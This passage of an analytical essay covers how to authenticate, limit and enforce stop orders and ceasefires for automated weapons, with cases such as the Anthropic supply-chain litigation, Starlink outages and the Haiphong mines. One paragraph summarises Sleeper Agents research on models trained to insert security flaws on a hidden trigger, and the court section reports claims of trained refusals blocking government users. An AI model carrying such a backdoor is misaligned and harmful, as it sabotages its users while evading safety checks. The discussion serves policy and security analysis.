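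The strongest way to check that an order is new is for the machine to send headquarters a random number, which headquarters includes in the signed order. A recording of an old order never matches. This method needs no clock, but it requires a working link in both directions, and transmitting can reveal the machine's position. It therefore suits restart orders better than emergency halts. There is usually time to exchange messages before a restart, and replaying an old restart order could set a halted force attacking again.

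Sending a stop order over several channels makes it harder to block. Suppose a force listens on three channels, and an enemy has a 30 percent chance of jamming each and a 1 percent chance of forging an order on each, independently. If the force obeys an order received on any one channel, the enemy blocks a genuine stop 2.7 percent of the time and forges one about 3 percent of the time. If the force requires matching orders on at least two channels, forgeries fall to 0.03 percent, but the enemy blocks a genuine stop 21.6 percent of the time. Independence is doubtful in practice, because one stolen key could work on all three channels, and an enemy with one powerful jammer may well have enough to jam all three.

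A second source can confirm a stop order after the vehicle has halted, which keeps the emergency signal fast. When the Polish forgeries became frequent, dispatchers began contacting drivers at once to ask whether anyone in the area had really sent the signal. If no one had, the trains left within a few minutes, Merchel said in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń radio-stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*. This works for trains because dispatchers and drivers can talk to each other and a waiting train is in little danger. A jammed drone may be unable to contact anyone, and it uses up its battery while it waits.

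### How much proof a stop should need

A wrongful attack can be irreversible, so it seems reasonable to accept a stop order on weaker proof than an order to attack. A halt may also have to come from someone without the right key, such as a soldier under fire from his own side or an ally whose equipment uses different codes. If headquarters has lost its building and its keys, a strict check would leave nobody able to stop the force. Merchel defends the radio-stop on the same grounds, since he would rather have some trains stop needlessly than have one fail to stop.

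The argument against a weak check on stop orders is that an enemy can choose when to exploit it. A stop order sent by mistake comes at a random moment, when the force may not be doing anything important, but a forger will wait until his own missiles are on their way or the drones he fears most are approaching. If the forgery works, he will repeat it.

Suppose that in 100 missions commanders send one genuine stop order, while an enemy tries to forge one on 20. A weak check rejects 1 percent of genuine orders but accepts half of the forgeries. A strict check rejects 5 percent of genuine orders and accepts one forgery in 1,000. Over the 100 missions, the results are:

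| Check | Expected failed stops | Expected false stops |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.01 | 10 |
| Strict | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The weak check is worthwhile only if a failed stop does about 250 times as much harm as a false one. On a peaceful border where hardly anyone forges orders, the weak check would be much easier to justify.

The case for accepting weakly authenticated stop orders is stronger if they cause only a short pause. Suppose such an order makes the machine hold fire for one minute, after which it resumes unless a fully authenticated order arrives. If a false stop would otherwise last 30 minutes, and the harm is proportional to the time lost, the threshold falls from 250 to about 8. This assumes that commanders can get the second order through within a minute. If the enemy jams that order, the machine will resume an attack that the commanders wanted to end.

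Like repeated stops by one official, repeated pauses would need a limit. Otherwise, the enemy could forge a new one every minute. If engineers allowed only two weakly authenticated pauses an hour, the enemy could use up both before a soldier needed one. The machine would still obey fully authenticated orders.

The pause seems worthwhile for attack drones that can circle and for ground robots near civilians. It doesn't suit an air-defense gun during a raid, or a one-way drone in its final dive, which can't wait safely.

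Stop orders that are harder to undo should also require stricter proof that they are genuine. A forged order to hold fire delays a machine by a minute, but a forged order to self-destruct destroys it and may kill people below. A self-destruct order therefore needs at least as much proof as an order to attack.

### A lawful trick or treachery

The law of war permits a good deal of deception. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I allows ruses, such as decoys, mock operations and misinformation, as long as they break no other rule. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that he is entitled to legal protection, or is obliged to give it, with the intention of betraying that belief. An example is pretending to surrender in order to shoot the soldiers who come forward.

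The US Army's 1956 field manual, *The Law of Land Warfare*, lists bogus orders that appear to come from the enemy's own commander among the legitimate ruses, which would cover the British broadcasts of 1943. But it treats falsely broadcasting to the enemy that the two sides have agreed an armistice as treachery. A soldier who obeys a false order to withdraw has misjudged who sent it, while one who puts down his rifle because of a false armistice has relied on the other side's good faith. If armies routinely abused that good faith, no one could arrange a real truce.

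A joint Army and Marine Corps handbook replaced the field manual in 2019. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, first published in 2015, adds that the ban on misusing enemy flags, insignia and uniforms does not cover enemy codes and passwords. The Pentagon manual forbids killing or wounding by perfidy but, unlike the protocol, does not include capture in that ban.

Under these rules, a forged message ordering a drone to hold fire or fly home is probably a lawful ruse, even if the sender used a stolen code, because it imitates the drone's own headquarters and implies nothing about a truce. Jamming a genuine order is generally lawful too.

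A forged signal that puts machines into a special ceasefire mode is harder to classify. One argument against calling it perfidy is that perfidy requires someone to hold a belief, and a program has none. The opposing argument is that people wrote the ceasefire mode to honor truces, so a forger who triggers it exploits their good faith through the machine. Crews who see every gun on their side switch to ceasefire mode may also conclude that the war has paused and leave their shelters. If the forger intended that and then kills them, the case for perfidy seems strong, because he has used their false belief in a truce to kill them.

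An enemy who forges a stop order and destroys only the halted machines, hurting nobody, does not clearly violate Article 37, which covers harm to people. The 1956 manual's objection to a false armistice is not limited to such harm. Neither text was written with machines in mind, so a court would have some freedom to decide either way. Armies could reduce the uncertainty by using one signal for ordinary halts and another for ceasefires. An enemy who forged the ceasefire signal would then struggle to claim that he had only imitated a routine order.

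A forger may also become responsible for what the machines do when they stop. If he sends a false self-destruct order to 200 drones over a city, he has chosen where the wreckage and warheads will fall. He should therefore have to weigh the expected harm to civilians first, as he would before firing his own weapons.

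## Misuse of the stop by insiders and suppliers

An officer who holds the signing key, or a company that maintains the software, can issue an illegitimate stop order without stealing a key or breaking into the system, as an enemy would have to. Their orders pass every check, because a digital signature shows which key signed an order but not why.

### Insiders with genuine codes

In early 2010 more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or that their horns would not stop. Their dealer had fitted the cars with remote immobilizers to use on customers who fell behind on payments. Police arrested a 20-year-old whom the dealer had recently laid off. The dealer had closed his account, but police said he logged in with a colleague's and worked through the customer list. He did not need to forge a command, and the immobilizers worked as designed.

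A military insider, like a forger, can choose when the stop happens. Suppose a city faces ten one-hour air raids a year and its guns stop once for half an hour. If the stop happens by mistake at a random time, it overlaps a raid only if it starts during one of 15 hours in the year's 8,760, a chance of about 0.17 percent. An insider who tells the enemy when the guns will be silent can ensure that the stop coincides with a raid.

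Making the force easier to stop raises the risk of misuse because more people can trigger the stop. If 50 officers can each stop the force alone, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of yielding to bribery, blackmail or persuasion, the chance that at least one yields in a given year is about 5 percent.

Some insiders would use a stop to win a domestic power struggle. A stop order that relies on obedience mainly disarms the people who are loyal. Hours before the attempted coup of July 15, 2016, Turkey's military chief received a warning and grounded all military aircraft. The plotters ignored the order, flew F-16s from a base near Ankara and bombed parliament that night.

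A cut-off circuit in each machine would have stopped the plotters' aircraft too, unless the plotters had removed it. Such circuits would help a lawful government stop weapons that rebels have seized. But if the plotters hold the codes, they can halt the units that would resist them and leave their own running.

The German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 misused Valkyrie, an official emergency plan for the reserve army, to issue orders for taking control of Berlin. The major sent to seal off the government quarter changed sides after speaking to Hitler by telephone. A machine that received a valid code would simply carry out the order, so someone outside the plot would have to notice the order and challenge it.

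### The Anthropic dispute

A supplier's access to its product can raise the same concern. In 2026 two federal courts considered whether Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, could disable or alter the models while they were in military use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence.

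US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In late 2025 the Department of Defense told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The formal designations followed in early March, under two laws.

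Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, set out the technical case in a four-page memo, writing that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of backdoors, hidden means of access or control. On March 17 he told the court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

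Michael also complained that Anthropic's leaders had told the department, in a December 2025 meeting, that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had assured the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

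Anthropic answered that it had no way to do what Michael described. According to its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, a deployed model does not change, and the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud companies then test and approve. The two bans were contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the appeals court the same.

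The government did not rebut this evidence. Michael's next declaration, a week after the first, dealt only with the risk from updates, and government lawyers later described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning sabotage hidden in a future version.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that open disagreement over a contract is not such a risk. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

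A month later the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The decision applies a 2018 law with broader wording, which covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. As quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but thought them irrelevant under this law.

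The refusals are weaker evidence than they seem. The government repeatedly cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the one made for national security work. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the law, so it should cover only similarly hostile or deceptive acts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that, on the majority's reading, a software company could count as a risk because it can send updates or cut off a customer who does not pay. That would cover many military suppliers.

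Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the court had not yet decided, but Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law stays in force, and the California court's permanent injunction blocks the other designation (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

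Neither court found that Anthropic could switch off a model already running on military systems, but the company can cut off access to a model on its own service. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to keep its two most advanced models from foreign nationals, and the company shut off access for every customer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). If an army rents targeting software that runs on the supplier's service, the supplier can stop the software regardless of what the contract permits.

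A refusal trained into a model works without any connection to the supplier. Someone could train the software that directs a gun to refuse to fire during a raid, and the crew would face a false stop months later. Ordinary testing should find most such refusals, but it could miss one that depends on a secret trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. So a poisoned update is technically possible, from Anthropic as much as from its competitors, but the experiment is not evidence that any supplier has sent one.

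### Starlink, fighter jets and buses

SpaceX has had the power to cut off a service that an army at war relied on. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered a cut in Starlink coverage in late September 2022, while Ukrainian troops were advancing in the south. Its sources said at least 100 terminals lost service. Troops lost contact with drones, and a Ukrainian official said an attempt to surround Russian forces at Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In October 2022, the Financial Times had also reported outages at the front, so the loss of service is well supported, but the claim that Musk ordered it depends on unnamed sources.

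People often confuse this with Musk's refusal to switch on coverage near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack by drone boats. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had turned the service off, then corrected the account.

In early 2026 SpaceX used its control of Starlink to help Ukraine. Russian troops had obtained Starlink terminals and fitted some to attack drones. Working with the Ukrainian government, SpaceX restricted service for fast-moving terminals, and in February it cut off terminals in Ukraine that were not on an approved list. Musk said the measures had worked, and Russian military bloggers complained of widespread outages. Some Ukrainian units also lost service because they had not yet registered their privately bought terminals. The Institute for the Study of War judged that Ukrainian counterattacks that month probably took advantage of the Russian outage.

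The approved list let Ukraine help decide who stayed connected, but the company could still turn the service on or off. A government that depends on such a service for its drones has to consider what the owner might do in future wars as well as the current one.

The evidence is much thinner for another often-cited example, the 2025 argument over the F-35, an American fighter flown by many allies. In March of that year the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and European politicians began to ask whether it could also disable their jets. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defense company, told the newspaper Bild that a kill switch was more than a rumor, but offered no proof. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that one existed, as did Belgian and Swiss defense officials, and nobody has publicly demonstrated one.

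Most F-35 operators need US-managed software for maintenance, spare parts from a shared pool, and data files that help the aircraft recognize threats. GAO found that only about 55 percent of US F-35s were fit to fly a mission in March 2023, partly because of repair delays and missing parts, even though those jets had their government's full support. Withholding parts and data could ground an ally's fleet over weeks or months, which would be quite effective as political pressure. It would be useless as an emergency halt because it could not turn back a jet already in the air.

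In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, tested a bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL inside a mine, where rock blocked outside signals. Yutong had remote access to its bus, including the battery and power controls, for software updates and diagnostics. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but could not drive it remotely. The VDL bus did not accept over-the-air updates.

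Yutong said it used the connection for maintenance and protected the data. Ruter did not report that anyone had stopped a bus, and it did not find a button made for that purpose. But a supplier does not need such a button to stop a bus if its connection can rewrite the power controls.

### The case against any remote stop

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, rejected kill switches altogether in August 2025. Some US politicians wanted chips that could report their location, to prevent smuggling, and Chinese regulators had questioned the company about alleged backdoors in a chip sold in China. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them, because hackers and hostile governments would exploit them. He compared a built-in kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, an arrangement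 similar to the one the Austin drivers had.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers would avoid chips that Washington could turn off. But good evidence supports the security argument. In Greece in 2004 and 2005, intruders took over a wiretapping function built into Vodafone's telephone exchanges for the authorities. They used it to listen to more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

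One reply is that even without a stop switch, someone with the right key can disable a machine that accepts software updates by radio, as the Norwegian test suggests. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, describes chips that avoid a permanent remote channel by requiring a renewable license to keep working at full capability, though someone still has to guard the key that signs the licenses.

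Reber himself accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses and controls them. Applied to weapons, that distinction makes his argument persuasive against a stop that a manufacturer controls, but much less so against one whose keys only the army holds. The army's own stop still gives attackers another way in, but that risk is worth accepting for machines that could otherwise keep fighting through a truce.

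A company can check a government that misuses weapons more safely by refusing to sell than by keeping a veto after delivery, as some people would want. If the company refuses, the army knows it won't get the weapons and can look elsewhere. If the company shuts them off after delivery, it could leave soldiers without them in the middle of a battle.

### Limiting how far one stop can reach

An army cannot rule out a disloyal officer or a compromised supplier, but it can limit what either could do alone. It might grade its stop orders like this:

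| Reach | Who must sign | How long it lasts | Who gets an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | Its operator | Until the operator lifts it | The unit's commander |
| One unit or district | One officer | 15 minutes, unless a second officer agrees | Headquarters and neighboring units |
| One region | Two officers from separate organizations | One hour, unless they renew it | The defense ministry and the head of government |
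| Whole force | Three of five code holders | Until the government lifts it | All five holders and every regional command |

Requiring more signatures for wider stops reduces the risk of a false stop, as in the voting arithmetic. It matters that the signers come from separate organizations, because two officers in the same office may belong to the same plot.

The machines themselves have to enforce the limits on which of them each officer can halt. If 1,000 machines share a key, an officer who is allowed to halt only one district can use it to halt them all. If the army divides them into 20 equal groups with different keys, a thief with one key can stop only 50 machines, or 5 percent of the force. But the force still needs a way to stop every machine at once in an emergency. If the only way to stop everything were to reach 20 group commanders, and each had a 10 percent chance of being out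 of contact, two groups would keep fighting on average.

Pauses that expire limit the harm if an insider acts once and then flees or loses access. An insider who stays at the console can order another pause when the first expires, so repeated stops must also be limited, for example by requiring another officer to review the first pause before a second can take effect.

Alerting other commanders to a stop gives them a chance to cover the gap or challenge the order. If missiles are due in three minutes, an alert to a neighboring battery helps more than one to a distant ministry. Alerts should also travel by a different route from the stop, because the people who run the network may be part of a plot. In July 1944 the German army's chief signals officer was one of the conspirators against Hitler, and he tried to cut communications with Hitler's headquarters.

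Splitting the stop codes among several holders, as Frankel proposed for missiles, prevents one person from halting everything. It also keeps the stop available, whereas Frankel's disable code would give it up altogether.

Suppliers need different limits. The June 2026 presidential memorandum calls for contracts that prevent them from disabling military AI, but a contract cannot close an undiscovered connection. The army can run each system in a shielded room and record what it tries to contact, as Ruter did with its buses in a mine. It can also keep its own copies of the software and spare parts, and install each update on a few machines before the rest. Ruter planned to delay signals to its buses so it could examine updates before they arrived.

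The key that approves software updates needs at least as much protection as the stop codes. A technician who can install new software on every machine could remove the district boundaries, cancel the time limits and switch off the alerts, and then stop the whole force without any of the five codes. Separate hardware should therefore hold the limits, and changing them should require someone to visit the machine.

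## Carrying out a ceasefire with automated forces

In a ceasefire, two armies that distrust each other have to stop fighting at about the same time, and some of their units will not have heard about it. Long before radio, negotiators usually handled this by setting a deadline late enough for orders to arrive, and they sometimes agreed in advance what to do about anyone who fought on.

### Old deadlines for slow orders

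The Treaty of Ghent, signed in December 1814, ended a war in which British and American ships were fighting in several oceans. Article 2 required both governments to send out orders to stop fighting immediately after ratification. To allow for sailing times, it set a deadline for each region, after which each side had to return any ship it captured. The deadline was 12 days after ratification off most of the North American coast (GovInfo). It was 30 days for the other parts of the North Atlantic, 40 for the Mediterranean and the Baltic, 60 for the South Atlantic, 90 elsewhere south of the equator and 120 for all remaining waters (Trans-Lex). This applied even if the captor had not known about the peace.

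On June 30, 1815, the American sloop Peacock met a British brig, the Nautilus, in the strait between Java and Sumatra, about six weeks after the peace treaty's time limit for those waters. The British commander told the Americans that the war was over. The American captain suspected a trick, demanded that the brig lower its flag, and then opened fire. The attack killed several people on board the Nautilus, and he gave the brig back soon afterwards.

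By 1918 news traveled in minutes. Delegates signed the armistice at 5:10 a.m. on November 11, and a radio station on the Eiffel Tower announced it half an hour later, according to Behind Their Lines (2017), a blog about the war. The fighting was to stop at 11:00 a.m. The historian Joseph Persico estimated that 10,900 people were killed, wounded or missing that day, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Dead, wounded, missing in the final hours of World War I* (2018). The blog lists at least 2,738 dead. Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 023* gives over 3,000 killed and 8,000 wounded for the hours after the signing alone. Their total is close to Persico's, so they may be a whole-day estimate applied to a shorter period.

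Many of these casualties came from attacks that commanders could have canceled. The American commander, General John Pershing, later had to explain the losses to Congress. At 10:57:30 a US Navy railway gun fired at a target more than 20 miles away, with the shell timed to land seconds before the deadline.

In Korea, delegates signed the armistice at 10 a.m. on July 27, 1953, and it took effect 12 hours later. Artillery and aircraft kept attacking during the day. Both sides then had 72 hours to withdraw from a zone 4 km wide.

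The treaty of 1814 required forces to stop when they heard the news and made allowances for those that had not heard. Under the armistices of 1918 and 1953, units that had heard could keep attacking until the deadline. The older rule suits automated forces better. At the signing, each side would order every machine it can contact to stop, and the later deadline would apply only to machines it cannot reach. A government that hopes to take more ground before the deadline will resist this, but the casualties between the signing and the deadline in 1918 are a good reason to insist on it.

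### The mines off Haiphong

The closest precedent for standing down an automated force is the American mining of North Vietnam's ports, which President Nixon announced on television on May 8, 1972. Ribeiro da Silva's *Inside America's daring plan to mine Haiphong Harbor* describes the mining as a move to hasten the end of the war. The first mines stayed inactive for about three days so that foreign ships could leave. Over the following months, aircraft dropped more than 11,000 mines, none of which could receive an order to stop.

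The Navy began planning to remove the mines as soon as Nixon ordered the mining. It used only types that magnetic sweeping gear could set off, and programmed most of them to destroy themselves or become inert after a set time. It also knew roughly where they were, although mines dropped from aircraft never land exactly where the crew intends.

Under the Paris agreement of January 1973, the United States had to remove all the mines, disable them permanently or destroy them. Timers were already disabling or destroying many of the mines, but North Vietnam could not see whether they had worked. The clearance, Operation End Sweep, began on February 6. Helicopters towed sleds that imitated a ship's magnetic field. A mine exploded in Haiphong harbor on March 9, probably the only one to explode during the operation, according to Wikipedia's *Operation End Sweep*.

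That result could mean that the timers had worked as designed or that the sleds had missed live mines, and a harbor master in Haiphong had no way to tell which. So the Navy filled spaces in a landing ship, the USS Washtenaw County, with foam to make it nearly unsinkable. On June 20, 1973, the ship sailed along Haiphong's main channel to demonstrate that the water was safe, according to the Naval Historical Center's *USS Washtenaw County*.

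The demonstration was more convincing than a written assurance because the Americans risked their own ship and crew. But a ship tests only the water it passes through, and some naval mines explode only after several ships have gone by.

The clearance also became a bargaining tool. Washington suspended it on April 17 because it thought Hanoi was breaking other parts of the agreement, and resumed on June 18, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Mining and Mine Clearance in North Vietnam* (1998). The Navy dates the end of the operation to July 18, so the clearance was on hold for 62 of its 162 days. A government with sentry guns along a border could likewise leave them active until the other side conceded something else. Negotiators who want to prevent this need to make the duty to deactivate independent of every other promise.

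### Truces since 2025

On June 24, 2025, a few hours into a ceasefire between Israel and Iran, Israel accused Iran of firing missiles after the deadline, which Iran denied. Israeli aircraft were already on their way to retaliate when President Trump publicly told Israel to bring its pilots home. Israel said its aircraft destroyed one radar near Tehran and that it called off further attacks after Trump spoke to Prime Minister Netanyahu. The aircraft had crews, radios and enough fuel to return, and the flight to Tehran was long enough for the two leaders to speak by phone.

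In Ukraine, the parties have sometimes disagreed about what a truce covered. In March 2025 the White House described a partial truce as covering "energy and infrastructure", while the Kremlin said "energy infrastructure", according to ABC News' *Ukraine, Russia exchange deadly drone attacks amid ceasefire maneuvering* (2025). President Zelenskyy wanted the truce to include ports and railways. Ukraine counted 147 incoming drones in one night that week.

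A three-day truce in May 2026 had a clearer scope but did not stop the drones at the front. Russia said it had shot down 57 Ukrainian drones in 24 hours and had "responded in kind", while Ukraine accused Russia of air strikes and nearly 150 clashes, according to Fakti's *Russian Defense Ministry* (2026). Neither claim could be independently verified. However, neither side reported large air strikes during the truce, and Russia launched more than 200 drones the night it expired, according to Reuters' *Russian attacks in Dnipropetrovsk region kill six after ceasefire expires, officials say* (2026). The long-range strikes may have been easier to stop because a few headquarters order them, while thousands of separate crews fly the short-range drones.

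The most successful truce of the war was also one of the narrowest. From October 27 to November 1, 2026, both armies held their fire around part of Kherson so that a humanitarian mission could reach the town of Oleshky. Neither side reported a breach after the truce began, according to Axadle's *Longest Truce in Ukraine War Ends in Kherson*. A Ukrainian officer complained that Russian surveillance drones kept flying and that Russia moved up troops and ammunition.

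The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, shows what can happen when units are out of touch. A two-week ceasefire began early on April 8, Gulf time. Iran's supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, ordered every military branch to cease fire, and an alliance of Iran-backed groups in Iraq said it would suspend operations, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran war highlights*. Yet Long War Journal's *Despite ceasefire, Iran and its militias continue attacking regional states* (2026) records attacks after the announcement. OpIndia's *Missiles continue to fly in West Asia after ceasefire was announced* (2026) quotes the Emirati defense ministry, which reported engaging 17 ballistic missiles and 35 drones from Iran on April 8, and the Kuwaiti defense ministry, which reported intercepting 28 drones. The Emirati count covers the whole day, so it may include some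 weapons from before the announcement.

Hegseth blamed poor communications, saying that Iran's forces "can't really talk and coordinate", according to the transcript in U.S. Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As US Announces Ceasefire with Iran, Pentagon Says Forces Will ‘Stay Ready’* quotes his suggestion that Iran send a "carrier pigeon" to its remote troops. This fits Araghchi's earlier claim that isolated units were following instructions given in advance, although Hegseth was also boasting about how thoroughly the United States had wrecked Iran's command. Iran's decentralized forces still averaged about 120 attacks a day until the truce, according to Military Times' *US forces will be ‘hanging around’ Middle East after Iran ceasefire* (2026).

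A delayed order is a weaker explanation for attacks on the evening of April 9. Kuwait blamed Iran and its proxies for drone strikes on several sites that night. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said Iranian forces had launched nothing at any country during the ceasefire and that any attack must be the work of Israel or the United States, according to Mint's *Iran's IRGC denies attacking Gulf States as Kuwait condemns aggression* (2026). Business Standard's *Iran's IRGC denies attacking Persian Gulf states, blames US, Israel* (2026) raises the possibility that the Guard was using Iraqi militias so that it could deny involvement.

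Later reporting makes that more plausible. According to Reuters' *Iran's Revolutionary Guards set up covert Iraqi cells to attack Gulf neighbors* (2026), three Iraqi sources said that small covert cells set up by the Guard had launched at least seven drone attacks from southern Iraq between April 20 and May 17. If the sources were right, tracing those drones to their launch sites by radar would not have shown which government was responsible. Iran had the same difficulty assigning responsibility when explosions hit its Lavan refinery hours after the truce. According to KTVQ's *Hegseth says "we'll be hanging around" after Iran ceasefire announcement*, it was unclear whether American or Israeli forces were behind them.

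The governments also disagreed about whether the truce covered Lebanon. Pakistan, which had mediated, said it did, but Israel said it did not and struck more than 100 targets there within ten minutes on April 8, according to AP's *US, Israel and Iran agree to a 2-week ceasefire* (2026).

By June 28, Washington and Tehran were accusing each other of breaking a new 60-day interim agreement (RFE/RL, *Iran, US Trade Blame As Attacks Resume Despite Fragile Truce*). Iran stopped its attacks in late July after two nights without American strikes (Al-Monitor, *Iran says halts Middle East attacks as US holds fire*, 2026). The agreement expired on August 17 without a permanent deal (Scripps News, *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight*, 2026). In mid-November the two countries were in a stalemate, with an American naval blockade in place, and officials thought fighting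 could resume (Khaleej Times, *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens*, 2026).

### A stand-down, step by step

Suppose two governments with automated forces agree at noon on a truce that starts at midnight.

The parties to a ceasefire first need a common time standard. Marshal Foch's 1918 armistice order specified 11:00 French time because German clocks were an hour ahead. A modern agreement should give the deadline in Coordinated Universal Time, with a small allowance for clock errors. The order should go out on a signal reserved for ceasefires.

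The lead time has to be longer than the slowest stop, which will usually be that of a machine out of contact. Each type therefore needs its own cut-off for launches or renewals:

| Machine | How long it may continue without contact | Last launch or renewal before a midnight truce |
|---|---|---|
| Small attack drone | 30 minutes | 11:30 p.m. |
| Drone that circles in search of a target | 3 hours | 9:00 p.m. |
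| One-way drone flying 1,500 km at 180 km/h | 8 hours 20 minutes | 3:40 p.m. |
| Sentry gun with a one-day authorization | 24 hours | Midnight the night before |

At Ghent, negotiators let distant ships stop later than nearby ones, but here the long-range weapons make their last launches earlier so that everything stops at the same time. Twelve hours is too short for this force because of the sentry gun. If someone renewed its authorization at 11 a.m. and it then lost contact, it could fire until 11 a.m. the next day. The governments could move the deadline, or the gun's owner could send a technician to switch it off.

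More lead time also allows more attacks. Hegseth said American forces made over 800 strikes in the hours before the April 2026 ceasefire, according to Military Times. The thousand machines in the earlier example could make 72,000 attacks in 12 hours if they had the ammunition, so those still in contact should stop at the signing.

Next, each army recalls whatever it has in the air. Drones with working receivers turn back or fly to a place where they can crash safely. Headquarters lists the drones that don't respond, with each one's type, last known position and the latest time at which it could still attack.

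Automated forces also need boundaries, which diplomats have to define precisely. A program cannot apply a phrase such as "energy infrastructure", so someone has to turn it into a list of coordinates. Disagreements like those over railways in Ukraine and over Lebanon would then come up before the deadline. Buffer zones also have to be wider than the 4 km zone in Korea, which a drone flying at 100 km/h would cross in less than two and a half minutes. A commander who needs ten minutes to react to a stray drone at that speed needs a buffer of almost 17 km.

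During the truce, defensive guns could keep their narrow self-defense exemption, but they should not automatically attack the place a munition was fired from. The agreement should also state whether surveillance flights are a breach, because a gun that shoots down a camera drone could restart the fighting.

Each side then has to prove to the other that it has stopped. Before midnight, it could hand over a list of the machines it has lost contact with, which would warn the people in danger and make later excuses easier to check. An army will dislike revealing the number, but the list would help the enemy less after a truce than during a battle. To show that its sentry guns have stopped, a side could send its own officers to drive across the ground the guns cover, similar to the Haiphong demonstration.

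Finally, technicians put the machines into storage. They take out the batteries, keep the fuzes in a separate building and erase the target lists.

### One stray drone after midnight

Even a careful stand-down will miss a few machines. Suppose a northern crew launches a small drone ten minutes after the last permitted time, and the drone's radio and timer both fail.

| Time | Event | Northern log | Southern log |
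|---|---|---|---|
| 11:40 p.m. | The drone takes off and loses contact | Drone lost, presumed crashed | No entry |
| 12:07 a.m. | The drone hits a southern truck | No entry | Northern attack |
| 12:08 a.m. | A southern battery automatically shells the launch site | Southern attack, the first since midnight | Return fire |
| 12:09 a.m. | Northern guns automatically shell the southern battery | Return fire | Second northern attack |

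Neither side's log contains a false report of an attack, but each shows the other side as the violator. The original cause may hardly matter by the time anyone compares the logs.

How far the fighting spreads depends on *r*, the average number of new attacks that each attack provokes. If *r* is below 1, the expected number of attacks, including the first, is 1/(1 − *r*), which is two when *r* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If *r* is 2 and each round takes a minute, the total after nine minutes is 1,023. The best remedies therefore lower *r*, and they must take effect before the next automatic reply.

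A mandatory delay is the only remedy that is certain to work in time. Suppose the southern battery must wait ten minutes before it attacks a launch site, although it may still shoot down incoming weapons. By 12:17 the drone has run out of power, no second drone has arrived, and the strike looks much more like an accident. But the delay also gives an aggressor ten minutes without retaliation, in which a thousand machines could make a thousand attacks. The delay should therefore lapse if attacks exceed an agreed number. That number has to be low, because an opponent could keep its attacks just below it.

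A hotline makes the delay more useful because the southern commander can ask whether the drone was a stray, and the northern commander can check the list of silent machines. The northern commander's explanation is more believable if the drone was on a list that the south received before midnight. The number of attacks also helps show whether they were accidental. If an army had 10,000 machines and expected about ten strays, 40 attacks would be very unlikely to come from independent faults, although one software error could cause them all. A telephone call helped to limit the Israeli raid in June 2025, but a battery that returns fire within a minute leaves no time for a call.

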